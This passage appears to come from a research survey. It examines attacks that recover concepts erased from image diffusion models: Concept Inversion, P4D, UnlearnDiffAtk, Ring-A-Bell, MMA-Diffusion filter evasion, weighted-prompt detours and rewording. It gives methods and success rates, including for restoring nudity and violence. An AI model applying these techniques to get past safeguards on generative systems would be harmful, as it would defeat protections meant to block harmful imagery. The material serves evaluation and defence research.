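| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 56.2 | 65.6 |
| Negative prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 25.4 | 78.4 |
| SLD, medium setting | 23.0 | 79.5 | 20.6 | 72.0 |

Across the seven safeguards, average recognition of objects rose from 9.89 to 57.94 per cent. A celebrity detector's average for two film stars rose from 8.15 to 67.13 per cent, according to the paper's text, though its figures for each method average closer to 66. Fifty people rated on a five-point scale how closely pictures matched an artist's style, and the average rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

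Pham and colleagues called SLD at its strongest setting the hardest safeguard to circumvent. The table seems to conflict with this because it gives results for the medium setting. The strongest setting is more resistant, but it can change a picture's content completely. The attack failed on a few other erased models too, but those could also be bad at drawing unrelated things.

When Concept Inversion succeeds, it proves that the frozen model will draw a church for some input. This contradicts the 2023 claim that nobody could circumvent erasure even with the weights. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods act like input filters, blocking the concept's name and similar prompts while leaving the concept in the model. But the attack doesn't show that a hosted service is vulnerable, because its users can't insert an embedding.

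### P4D: matching the original model

The attack in *Prompting4Debugging*, known as P4D, produces a prompt that a user could type. The search needs the weights of both the erased model and the original. The original model first draws a church from an ordinary prompt P. P4D adds noise to the latent of that picture and looks for a new prompt P* that minimises

$$\lVert \varepsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,P,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,P^*,t)\rVert_2^2$$

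where θ* stands for the original weights and θ for the erased model's. If the original predicts +1 for "church", P4D looks for a prompt that makes the erased model predict +1 too. Two models that make the same predictions from the same noisy latent should end up with similar pictures.

Gradient descent makes small changes to an embedding, but a prompt can contain only tokens from a fixed vocabulary. P4D therefore keeps a continuous version of the prompt. At each step, it finds the token nearest to each embedding, computes the loss on those tokens, and uses the gradient to update the continuous version. One variant searches for 16 tokens from scratch, and another inserts a new token after every third token of the original prompt.

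The tests used only prompts for which the original model drew the concept and the safeguarded model didn't. A prompt counted as a failure of the safeguard if a judge found the concept in any of three images. The table gives the percentage of prompts that counted as failures for two objects erased with ESD.

| Input | Car | French horn |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random tokens | 4.68 | 0.50 |
| Random tokens inserted into the prompt | 22.71 | 18.85 |
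| The prompt's own words, shuffled | 22.47 | 14.65 |
| 16 optimised embeddings, not restricted to tokens | 33.73 | 25.02 |
| Optimised embeddings inserted into the prompt | 41.54 | 30.14 |
| P4D, 16 tokens from scratch | 40.42 | 62.62 |
| P4D, tokens inserted into the prompt | 34.87 | 29.50 |
| Either version of P4D | 56.64 | 72.74 |

Shuffling the words alone brought the car back for more than a fifth of the prompts. When P4D inserted tokens into an existing prompt, it beat random insertions by only about 12 percentage points for cars and 11 for French horns. Its advantage was much larger when it started from scratch, because 16 random tokens almost never produced either object.

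P4D can also help explain why SLD seemed so resistant to Concept Inversion. In the tests on sexual content, the 16-token version of P4D succeeded on 25.67 per cent of prompts against SLD's strongest setting. When the researchers switched SLD's guidance off during the search and back on for the test, the figure rose to 40.98 per cent. The guidance had been getting in the way of the search as well as blocking content. They compare this to "obfuscated gradients" in image classification, where a defence seems strong because it makes successful attacks hard to find. (The version that inserts tokens barely improved, from 38.69 to 39.11 per cent.)

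Prompts that worked on one safeguard didn't always work on another. Of the prompts found against ESD, 94.90 per cent also defeated SLD's strongest setting, but only 17.78 per cent of those found against SLD worked on ESD. The team had searched for the SLD prompts with SLD's guidance off, which amounts to searching the original model, so those prompts probably relied on links between text and image that ESD had edited. A developer who tested ESD only with the SLD prompts would greatly overestimate its reliability.

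### UnlearnDiffAtk: one picture and the erased model

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, removed the need for the original model. Their attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, makes use of the fact that a diffusion model can also classify pictures. Given a noisy picture and several candidate prompts, the model usually predicts the noise best with the prompt that describes the picture. If e(c) is the average squared error with prompt c, the probability that c is the right label is

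$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-e(c))}{\sum_j\exp(-e(c_j))}$$

The attacker picks a target picture of a church and looks for the prompt c′ that the erased model would consider its most probable label. This is the same as minimising the sum of exp(e(c′) − e(c_j)) over the other prompts c_j. That would be expensive, and it isn't obvious which other prompts to include. But each term has an upper bound:

$$\exp\big(e(c')-e(c_j)\big)\le\tfrac12\exp\big(2e(c')\big)+\tfrac12\exp\big(-2e(c_j)\big)$$

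The second part of the bound doesn't depend on c′, so the attacker can ignore it and minimise e(c′) alone. The final objective is the same as Concept Inversion's, except that the attacker uses a single picture and searches over tokens. UnlearnDiffAtk puts three tokens before an existing prompt for an object or a style, and five before the longer I2P prompts.

For each of these concepts, Zhang and colleagues tested 50 prompts. The table gives ASRs in per cent.

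| Erased concept | ESD, no attack | ESD, P4D | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | Forget-Me-Not, no attack | Forget-Me-Not, P4D | Forget-Me-Not, UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 14 | 56 | 60 | 52 | 98 | 96 |
| Parachute | 4 | 48 | 54 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| Tench (a fish) | 2 | 28 | 36 | 42 | 96 | 100 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 20 | 24 | 40 | 98 | 98 |
| Van Gogh's style | 2 | 30 | 32 | 10 | 54 | 56 |

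These ASRs include the prompts that work without an attack. For churches on ESD, 7 of the 50 prompts produced a church without an attack and 30 did so with UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack therefore succeeded on 23 of the 43 prompts that ESD had blocked, or 53 per cent. P4D's own tests excluded prompts that worked without an attack, so its published failure rates are not directly comparable with these ASRs.

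The two teams also disagree about whether the original model helps. In the P4D experiments, a baseline with nearly the same objective as UnlearnDiffAtk broke ESD's protection against nudity on 26.59 per cent of prompts, compared with 50.65 per cent for P4D with 16 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk slightly outperformed P4D in most tests and was about a quarter faster. The results may differ partly because UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the original prompt, which already describes most of the picture. Each team also had more reason to tune its own method than the other team's.

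The optimised attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, looks less impressive next to Zhang and colleagues' results with random tokens. ESD failed on 20.42 per cent of the nudity prompts without an attack and on 76.05 per cent with UnlearnDiffAtk. Adding random tokens, with a budget of 40 tries, made it fail on 57.75 per cent. Much of the measured weakness could therefore be exploited without optimisation, by repeatedly trying random additions to a prompt.

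Another attack changed only the random seed, which sets the starting noise, and had a reported success rate of 14.01 per cent. This is the average share of successful tries, not the share of prompts that succeeded at least once, which may be far higher over 40 tries. The figure therefore doesn't show that changing the seed works less well than changing the text.

A success with P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk shows that a short text can bring the concept back, so the weakness could affect a hosted service that uses the same erased model. But finding the text took about half an hour of computing per prompt and access to the weights, so an outsider might not be able to find it. Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on how the picture is judged. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that an attack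 can get a high attack success rate by fooling the detector. They also check whether the picture still matches the prompt, which they say the designs of Concept Inversion, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell don't take into account.

### Attacks that need only the text encoder

Many developers who erase concepts leave the text encoder alone, and Stable Diffusion's encoder is public. An attacker can therefore study how prompts turn into embeddings without access to the erased model. *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* describes an attack that does this, starting from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. For churches, a pair might be "a green hill with a church" and "a green hill". If f is the text encoder, the concept vector is the average difference over N pairs:

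$$\hat c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(P_i^{\text{with}})-f(P_i^{\text{without}})\right]$$

Averaging over varied pairs removes most of what is specific to hills or any other setting. Ring-A-Bell then adds the vector, multiplied by a strength η, to the embedding of an ordinary prompt P and searches for a real prompt whose embedding is as close as possible to the sum:

$$\min_{\hat P}\left\lVert f(\hat P)-\left(f(P)+\eta\,\hat c\right)\right\rVert^2$$

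The search uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidate prompts and keeps the best ones.

Suppose one entry of the embedding measured how strongly a prompt suggests a church (real embeddings aren't this simple). If adding a church to a prompt raises this entry by 0.7 on average, and "a village in the snow" has a value of 0.1, then at η = 3 the target is 0.1 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.2. That is probably higher than the value for any normal sentence about a church.

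For this reason, a higher ASR for Ring-A-Bell may mean that the new prompt found a gap in the erasure, or just that it asks for the concept more forcefully. A comparison with the original model can show which. The team tested 95 prompts likely to produce nudity and 250 likely to produce violence, generating one image for each. The table gives the percentage of images that a judge flagged.

| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
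|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.63 | 93.68 | 60.4 | 96.4 |
| ESD | 12.63 | 35.79 | 42.4 | 54.0 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 2.11 | 42.11 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Negative prompt | 4.21 | 34.74 | 28.0 | 80.0 |

The attack weakened ESD's protection against nudity, raising its rate from 24 to 38 per cent of the original model's. ESD also produced more violent images under attack, but its rate relative to the original's fell from 70 to 56 per cent, so it blocked a larger share of the violent images the original would have produced. The same is true of SLD's strongest setting. Negative prompts became less effective against violence, with their rate rising from 46 to 83 per cent of the original's.

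Ring-A-Bell's prompts are transferred attacks because the search never uses the model under test. A success therefore shows a practical weakness, but a failure is only weak evidence of safety. In 2023, the team tried four hosted services and got unwanted images from them, but three blocked nearly all of the unedited prompts.

*MMA-Diffusion* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) mainly targets filters. The text part of the attack starts with a prompt that a word filter would block, then searches for another that has a similar embedding, measured by cosine similarity, but contains no forbidden words. This search uses the encoder's gradients, which Ring-A-Bell's genetic search doesn't need.

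On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 83.37 per cent of these prompts produced sexual content in at least one of four images, averaged over three automatic judges. Yang and colleagues then reran the prompts on SLD's medium setting, where the figure was 76.73 per cent. With only one image per prompt, the figures were 67.54 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 53.37 per cent on SLD. SLD therefore reduced sexual content somewhat, but the reduction was much smaller when each prompt had four tries.

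MMA-Diffusion's image attack applies when a user gives the generator a picture to edit. It slightly changes that picture so that the output classifier fails to recognise the edited result as forbidden. This tests the classifier, not the erasure, because the model has already drawn the content. A successful text attack shows that the prompt got past a word list and that the model drew the content, but it doesn't show that erasure failed if the concept was never erased from that generator.

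### Recall or teaching?

Textual inversion was designed to make a generator draw things that weren't in its training data, such as a particular person's cat, which raises an objection to using Concept Inversion to test erasure. The search fits an embedding to pictures of churches, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 that embedding consists of 768 freely adjustable numbers. If the erased model then draws a church, the information about what churches look like might have remained in the model, or it might have come from the embedding. In the second case, the attack would succeed even if erasure had worked perfectly.

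Some of the results suggest that the pictures contribute something. After Concept Inversion, the ESD model produced recognisable churches 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 79.6 per cent for the original model. People also rated the recovered styles as closer to the artist's than the original model's imitations. Recall alone wouldn't obviously produce an improvement. But the original model was given only a plain prompt, and a learned embedding may just be a more effective prompt for what the model had already learned.

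Pham and colleagues ran two controls for this problem. In one, they trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving the digit 0 out of one model's training data, and used textual inversion to try to generate a 0 with each. In the other, they tried to generate four film characters with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appeared many times in a large web dataset that they used as a proxy for the model's training data. Gwen Stacy was rare there, and Spider-Man 2099 was absent because his film came out later. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit and the rare or absent characters.

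These controls make it unlikely that teaching alone explains the strongest recoveries. But the paper presents their results as sample pictures without success rates, so they don't show how much an embedding can teach. A closer control would be to run the same attack on a full-sized generator trained without any images of churches, then subtract its success rate from the erased model's.

The Forget-Me-Not result in the Concept Inversion table provides incidental evidence that a learned embedding can't make every model produce every concept. The search used 30 church pictures and could adjust the embedding freely, but it still produced no recognisable churches. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Pham and colleagues had to choose their own settings for the erasure and may have damaged the model more generally. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model erased with the same method drew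 a church for 52 per cent of prompts without any attack.

Another possible control is to learn the embedding from half of the church pictures and measure the noise-prediction error on the other half. A low error would show that the embedding had not merely stored details of particular photographs, though it might still have learned from the pictures what churches in general look like. Pham and colleagues did not report this test, but they did put the recovered concepts into new scenes and got results similar to the original model's. That makes simple copying less likely, but textual inversion can also put a newly taught cat into new scenes.

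They also found that embeddings learned on an erased model worked on the original, and took this as evidence that erasure had only moved the concept to a different input. But the two models have most of their learned information in common, so an embedding that supplied the concept to the erased model might well supply it to the original too.

An attack that searches only over tokens gives stronger evidence of recall, because tokens can carry so little information. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits. UnlearnDiffAtk's three tokens can therefore carry about 47 bits, far too few to store the details of a photograph, while a free embedding stored at 16 bits per number takes up 12,288 bits. The table compares the attacks on this point.

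| Attack | Pictures used in a search | What the search can adjust | Controls that bear on the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Inversion | 6 to 30 for a style, person or object | 768 free numbers | Concepts missing from the training data |
| P4D | One from the original model | 16 tokens (about 250 bits), or tokens inserted into a prompt | Random tokens, shuffled words, free embeddings |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | One target picture | 3 to 5 tokens (47 to 78 bits) | Random tokens, target pictures from another model |
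| Ring-A-Bell | None | Up to 77 tokens | Works from text alone |

Random tokens carry no information about any picture, so their success against ESD, on 57.75 per cent of the nudity prompts, must come from information the model retained after erasure. The P4D experiments also suggest this. If success depended on the input supplying information about the concept, free embeddings should have clearly outperformed tokens. They were only slightly better for cars, and for French horns the 16-token search succeeded more than twice as often as the corresponding search over embeddings.

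P4D copies the original model's predictions, which might pass on some of that model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues checked for a similar problem in UnlearnDiffAtk by changing the source of its target pictures. Its ASR for churches was 60 per cent whether the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that ESD had edited, or from version 2.1, so the attack didn't depend on help from the original model. Ring-A-Bell goes further and searches without any pictures.

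Finding a prompt made of ordinary tokens that produces the concept doesn't fully prove that the model kept it. A few words could describe a church through its parts, such as a tower and coloured glass, and a model that had truly lost the concept might assemble a convincing one. Van Gogh's style is harder to build from a short description, so this is less likely to explain why UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the style from ESD for 32 per cent of prompts.

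The controls support recall as the main explanation for ESD, on which most of them were run. They don't justify treating Concept Inversion's 57.94 per cent as a measure of how much knowledge the seven safeguards left behind, because an unknown part of it may come from the pictures. This objection is even stronger for attacks that reconstruct a picture from a specially chosen starting noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) used scrambled pictures of churches to examine it for these attacks.

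### Which of these attacks are still in use

The success rates in this section are now mainly of historical interest. They come from the first generation of attacks, mostly on safeguards for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and some developers have since trained their erasure methods to withstand this kind of search.

The attacks themselves have stayed in use longer. *TINA* (2026) still names P4D, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk as the main attacks that search over tokens, and Concept Inversion as the example of one that searches over embeddings. Li and colleagues compare their new attack with Concept Inversion, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and a more recent attack that searches over images. They leave out MMA-Diffusion, which is consistent with that attack's focus on filters.

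Researchers in 2026 mainly criticize where these attacks search. *TINA* points out that nearly all of them assume the attacker has to reach the concept through the model's text input. A developer could block every prompt and embedding that such a search can find, and the model could still draw the church from a suitable starting noise.

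## Combining harmless prompts and rewording the request

Some tests of an erased model don't require a search for an optimised prompt. The tester combines several ordinary prompts in one picture, or asks for the concept in ordinary but more specific words. Optimised prompts usually exploit a gap close to the concept's name, while these tests use inputs further from the name that the developer had no reason to edit.

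### Adding and subtracting prompts

Classifier-free guidance steers a picture with one prompt. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how a sampler can use several prompts at once. They wanted better pictures of complicated scenes, because generators such as DALL-E 2 often gave one object's attributes to another.

Suppose a picture x should fit several descriptions c₁ to cₙ. By Bayes' rule, its probability is proportional to p(x) times the probability of all the descriptions given x. If the descriptions are independent given the picture, that second factor splits into a product:

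$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)\propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(c_i\mid x)\propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x\mid c_i)}{p(x)}$$

The last step applies Bayes' rule again to each description. Taking logarithms, as in the derivation of ESD's target, turns the product into a sum of noise predictions, with a weight wᵢ for each prompt:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c_i,t)-\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\right]$$

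With a single prompt, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. As an example with two prompts, suppose that for one entry of the latent, the unconditional prediction is 0, the prediction for "a hill" is 0.4 and the prediction for "a church" is 1. If both weights are 7.5, the hill prompt adds 3 and the church prompt adds 7.5, for a total of 10.5.

The independence assumption means that, for someone who can see the picture, learning that "church" describes it doesn't change the odds that "hill" does. This is reasonable for a finished picture but less accurate for a half-denoised one, where noise hides details that both descriptions depend on, so in practice the sum is an approximation.

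Dividing by p(c|x) instead of multiplying by it gives the prompt c a negative weight, which steers the picture away from c. Liu and colleagues warn that negation alone is ill-defined, since the opposite of "dark" could be a bright picture or random noise, so they always combine a negated prompt with a prompt for something the picture should contain.

### Undoing a reversed direction

A negative weight can bring back a concept erased with ESD, because ESD trains the model to predict the reverse of the original direction for the concept's name. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the edit changed the prediction for "church" from 1 to −1, and ordinary guidance then gave −7.5. With a weight of −7.5 instead, the result is 0 + (−7.5) × (−1 − 0) = +7.5, the same push that the original model gave. More generally, ESD multiplies the concept direction by −η, so a weight of −w/η restores the push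 that the original model gave at weight w. A larger η doesn't prevent this, because a smaller negative weight is then enough.

This calculation assumes that training reaches its target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction at 0. The U-Net uses the same weights with and without a prompt, so the unconditional prediction will probably move a little. If it moves to −0.2, the result is −0.2 + (−7.5) × (−1 + 0.2) = 5.8, so most of the push remains. In a real model, the reversal would also have to be accurate across thousands of entries and at every denoising step.

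The argument applies only to methods that reverse a direction. UCE and Ablating Concepts redirect the concept's name to something else, so if "church" now means "building", giving "church" a negative weight steers the image away from buildings. Gradient ascent and task vectors make pictures of churches less likely for any prompt and don't store a reversed church direction under the name. SLD doesn't edit the model's weights.

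### Reaching the concept by a detour

*Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (Petsiuk and Saenko, 2024) presents attacks that apply to more methods. They are based on the observation that most erasure methods edit the model only at the concept's name and do not control the effect on other inputs. The paper does not test the sign change described above.

Let g(c) be the push that the edited model gives for prompt c, g*(c) the push that the original model gave, and y the push that the developer chose as a replacement. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the edit as a mixture:

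$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y+\left(1-\lambda(c)\right)g^*(c)$$

The degree of modification λ is close to 1 at the erased concept t. Their hypothesis is that it decays exponentially with distance from t. (This is a simplification, because an edit can also change a prediction in some third direction, and then no single λ describes it.)

If the hypothesis holds, the tester can get the concept back with two prompts. One merges the erased concept with an unrelated concept d, and the other asks for d alone. Adding the first and subtracting the second gives

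$$g(t+d)-g(d)\approx g^*(t+d)-g^*(d)=g^*(t)$$

The approximation improves as d gets further from t. The final equality holds only if the original model's pushes add up, as they do in Liu and colleagues' formula.

In the church example, the original push was 7.5. If an unrelated concept has a push of 3, the merged prompt originally gave 10.5. ESD's replacement for the church is −7.5. If λ is 0.2 at the merged prompt and 0 at the unrelated one, the edited model gives 0.2 × (−7.5) + 0.8 × 10.5 = 6.9 for the merged prompt. Subtracting the unrelated concept's 3 leaves 3.9, about half of the original push towards churches. If λ were 0.05 at the merged prompt, the result would be 6.6.

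In the experiments, the tester added these terms to a normal prompt that still named the erased concept. If ESD reverses that prompt completely, one detour gives −7.5 + 3.9 = −3.6, which points away from churches. Three detours of the same strength would give −7.5 + 3 × 3.9 = +4.2, which points toward them. This is a reason to use several detours, as one of the attacks does.

Another attack targets methods that replace the concept with an anchor, such as "city hall" for "church". If the edit leaves the anchor a unchanged, then

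$$g(t)-g(a)=\left(1-\lambda(t)\right)\left[g^*(t)-g^*(a)\right]$$

Unless an edit is complete, it leaves some of the difference between a church and a city hall, which a larger weight can amplify. An edit that is 90 per cent complete, for example, leaves a tenth of the difference. Petsiuk and Saenko recommend a broad category as the anchor, such as "robot" for R2-D2, because subtracting "robot" then also removes much of R2-D2.

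The hypothesis fits UCE less well. UCE's edit to the keys and values is linear, so if the merged prompt's embedding were exactly the sum of two embeddings, subtracting one of them would give the edited church rather than the original. A detour can work on UCE only because the text encoder and the rest of the U-Net are not linear.

Petsiuk and Saenko tested the object attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 15 erased objects and characters. A language model wrote 20 prompts for each, and each prompt produced five images. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how closely each image matched the concept's name. They counted the images that scored above a given percentile of the original model's scores instead of averaging the scores, because two half-matching images can have the same average as one clear match and one miss. If the threshold is the 80th percentile,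 for example, 20 per cent of the original model's own images score above it by definition.

The attacks raised the rate for every method at every threshold shown, though the paper gives the averages as bar charts without exact figures. Ablating Concepts was easy to circumvent after the recommended 100 updates and harder after 200, as the anchor formula would lead one to expect. ESD-u and UCE resisted better, but the attacks still multiplied their rates and sometimes recovered the concept where ordinary prompts had never succeeded. Their greater resistance came with side effects. After erasing R2-D2, ESD-u often failed to draw C-3PO as well, and UCE added gold textures to the background of most C-3PO pictures.

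On 95 I2P prompts, the attacks also brought back nudity that ESD-u, UCE and Selective Amnesia had suppressed, in some cases producing more of it than the original model did. As with Ring-A-Bell, part of the increase may come from a stronger request for nudity, because only the edited models received the extra guidance.

A detour requires only a sampler that accepts several prompts with positive and negative weights. It doesn't require optimisation or access to the model's parameters. Some hosted services offer such a sampler, and anyone who runs the model locally can add one, but the attack isn't available on a service with a single text box. A successful detour suggests that the erasure works by avoidance, which Lu and colleagues describe as interference with the model's internal guidance.

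Petsiuk and Saenko conclude that a defence has to change the model's response to all prompts, not only those near the concept's name. Their conference poster gives the example of subtracting the original push for the concept from the push for every prompt. By their own arithmetic, that rule would not stop a detour, because the same term would appear in both g(t+d) and g(d) and cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other. The edit would instead have to remove whatever part of each prompt's push points towards the concept, so that no weighted sum could contain it.

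### Asking in more specific words

Most users cannot set weights, but they can all reword a prompt. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation) to test how far erasure extends to more specific requests. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 parent categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names one object and can add one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. Because any attribute can be left out, each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and the dataset has 5,056.

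They tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with four images per prompt. Besides UCE, MACE and ESD, they tested RECE, another closed-form method; SPM, which adds a small adapter to the model; and AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial prompts in training but, as *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out, works only with text. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP found the object, and how often an attribute appeared on the wrong object. Three other models, which answered yes-or-no questions about the images, gave similar results.

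| Method | Erased object, all 64 wordings | Objects that should remain | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Adding an adjective or two brought the erased object back in roughly a quarter to a third of images. In one example, every method suppressed "bird", but the model still drew a red bird when asked for one. The object came back more often the further the prompt was from the erased name, measured by either embedding distance or the number of added attributes.

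The results behind these averages varied widely between objects. When Saha and colleagues erased teddy bears, CLIP still detected teddy bears in 34.7 per cent of UCE's images, 77.2 per cent of MACE's and 85.9 per cent of SPM's. UCE's rate for forks was much lower, at 9.5 per cent, but forks may not be easier to erase, because the original model's rate was only 37.3 per cent.

Erasing a parent category worked far worse. After the developer erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and other kinds of vehicle still produced vehicles in 91.6 to 95.4 per cent of images, depending on the method, compared with 95.7 per cent for the original model. The rate stayed above 80 per cent for every method in seven of the 11 categories. (The paper's text gives eight in one place and six in another.) It fell furthest for "kitchen" and "indoor", to between about 57 and 66 per cent.

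Not all of these are clear failures. "Outdoor" is the dataset's label for a group that includes benches, stop signs and parking meters, and few people would expect a ban on the word to remove benches. "Vehicle", "animal" and "food" are better tests, because a developer who erases one of them almost certainly means to erase its members too. The result for vehicles also makes sense, since a prompt can request a bicycle without using the word "vehicle".

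Erasure also damaged objects that it should have left alone. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup", CLIP found a cup in less than 10 per cent of images from each of the four methods compared, but recognition of wine glasses also fell, from 91.2 per cent to between 41.5 and 47.4 per cent. Erasing "blue couch" removed the ability to draw a blue chair. Damage was generally worse for concepts close to the erased one. The edits also missed some kinds of couch that they should have erased.

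The overall damage in the SEE tests is hard to reconcile with earlier results. UCE preserved unerased classes much better in tests by its own developers, and almost perfectly in tests by MACE's developers. Harder prompts can't fully explain the difference, because the original model scored 92.2 per cent on the same prompts. Similarity to the erased object can't fully explain it either, because most of the objects that should remain have little in common with that object. Someone choosing a method would want an independent replication before relying on either the SEE result or the near-perfect one.

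The last column of the table comes from prompts with two objects, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", after the developer had erased "couch" from the model. The plant often turned blue. Attributes already ended up on the wrong object in 35 per cent of the original model's images, and erasure raised this by 17 to 26 percentage points. The attention maps suggest that when an object is erased, the adjective describing it can attach to another object in the prompt. In one case, erasing "bench" shifted the attention for "wooden" from the bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

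Saha and colleagues tried to fix this by erasing all 63 attribute variants of an object. Erasing them all at once still left recognisable couches and teddy bears. Erasing them one after another worked much better, although models treated with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. Erasing a whole category this way would require a long list. The eight vehicles in the dataset have 512 prompts between them, even with only three attributes, and erasing 500 artists with UCE had already caused image quality to collapse.

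### When only the combination is forbidden

A developer who erases "vehicle" wants every kind of vehicle gone, but sometimes each part of a forbidden picture is acceptable and only the combination is not. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Superman, whom a model might rebuild from a man, blue tights and a red cape after a developer has erased his name. The paper's main example is children and wine, which are each harmless alone but together can make a picture of underage drinking.

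Erasing a single concept can't fully solve this problem, because it would mean giving up all pictures of children or all pictures of wine. Listing the forbidden combinations is also impractical. A hundred concepts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and different combinations can show the same thing, such as "kids drink wine" and "boys drink beer". Researchers have also used language models to split forbidden requests into innocuous parts, which makes the problem harder.

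Nie and colleagues use language models on the developer's side. In their method, CoGFD, one language model lists other combinations with the same theme and the concepts that make up each one, while a second checks the list for errors. The developer then fine-tunes the generator to minimise

$$L=\alpha\,e^{-D(m)}+(1-\alpha)\,e^{\sum_i D(c_i)}$$

Here m is a combination, the cᵢ are its parts, and D measures how far the edited model's noise predictions for a prompt have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original. The first term rewards a large change for "kids drink wine", and the second penalises any change for "kids" or "wine". The first term also approaches zero as the change grows, so increasing it further brings little benefit, whereas plain gradient ascent has no such limit.

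CoGFD measures D only over the early denoising steps, when the broad layout of a picture forms. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this lowered the CLIP score for the erased combinations from 33.13 to 22.38, and the score for their parts only from 31.40 to 29.75. Training on the last quarter of the steps instead lowered the combinations' score only to 30.97. Without the links between combinations and their parts, the score for the parts dropped to 25.02, so the model forgot much more than it should have.

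A test with painting styles shows the difference from ordinary erasure. Nie and colleagues took 100 pairs of an object and a style, such as a cat in sketch style, and trained each method until classifiers no longer recognised either the object or the style in pictures of that pair. They then asked for the same object in other styles and for other objects in the same style. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the part that should have survived.

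| Method | Same object, other styles | Same style, other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| Ablating Concepts | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |

ESD removed the sketched cat largely by damaging the model's ability to generate both cats and sketches. SalUn, which uses gradients to choose the weights to edit, preserved cats but lost sketches. CoGFD preserved most of both. Every method had to erase the target pair completely, so none could score better by making a weaker edit.

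Their other main test compares the methods less fairly. It covers ten inappropriate themes, such as underage driving, with 100 combinations for each. For each theme, the researchers gave each method one combination, generated five images for each of the other 99, and had people judge the 495 images. CoGFD produced far fewer inappropriate images than the other five methods on every theme, but it was the only method that expanded the one combination into a longer list. The test therefore measures the combined effect of the language models' list and the edit. Giving UCE or ESD the same list would have separated the two effects.

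None of these tests used an adaptive attack. An obvious one would use the composed predictions of Liu and colleagues. CoGFD keeps the predictions for "cat" and "sketch" close to the original model's. A user who can give the sampler two weighted prompts could add those predictions together and should get much the same sketched cat as before the erasure, without asking for the erased combination. Preventing that by editing the weights would mean damaging the predictions for "cat" or "sketch", which CoGFD was designed to avoid.

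## Testing erasure through images, noise and further training

When every text attack fails, the model may have lost the concept, or another kind of input may still bring it back. Researchers have therefore tested other inputs, such as an unfinished picture or starting noise calculated to produce a given image. Most of these tests need the model's weights, and some also need the original model, so they are mainly useful for showing what erasure leaves behind.

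### Avoidance and removal

Lu and colleagues describe two ways that erasure can work. In avoidance, the edit changes what the prompt steers the picture towards, so the word "church" leads to something else. In removal, the prompt still steers towards churches, but the edit has made pictures of churches unlikely. The model then produces something similar that it still draws well, perhaps another kind of stone building.

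If a method makes the model avoid the church, some other input should bring it back, and pictures of unrelated things should be almost as good as before. If the method removes the church from the model, no input should bring it back, but pictures of similar things may also get worse. Real methods can fall in between.

Lu and colleagues went beyond prompting for the erased concept by name in their tests on ten objects and three styles. Besides UCE, ESD, gradient ascent and task vectors, they tested STEREO and RECE, which are designed to resist attacks. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the last column gives the percentage for concepts that should have survived.

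| Method | By name | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
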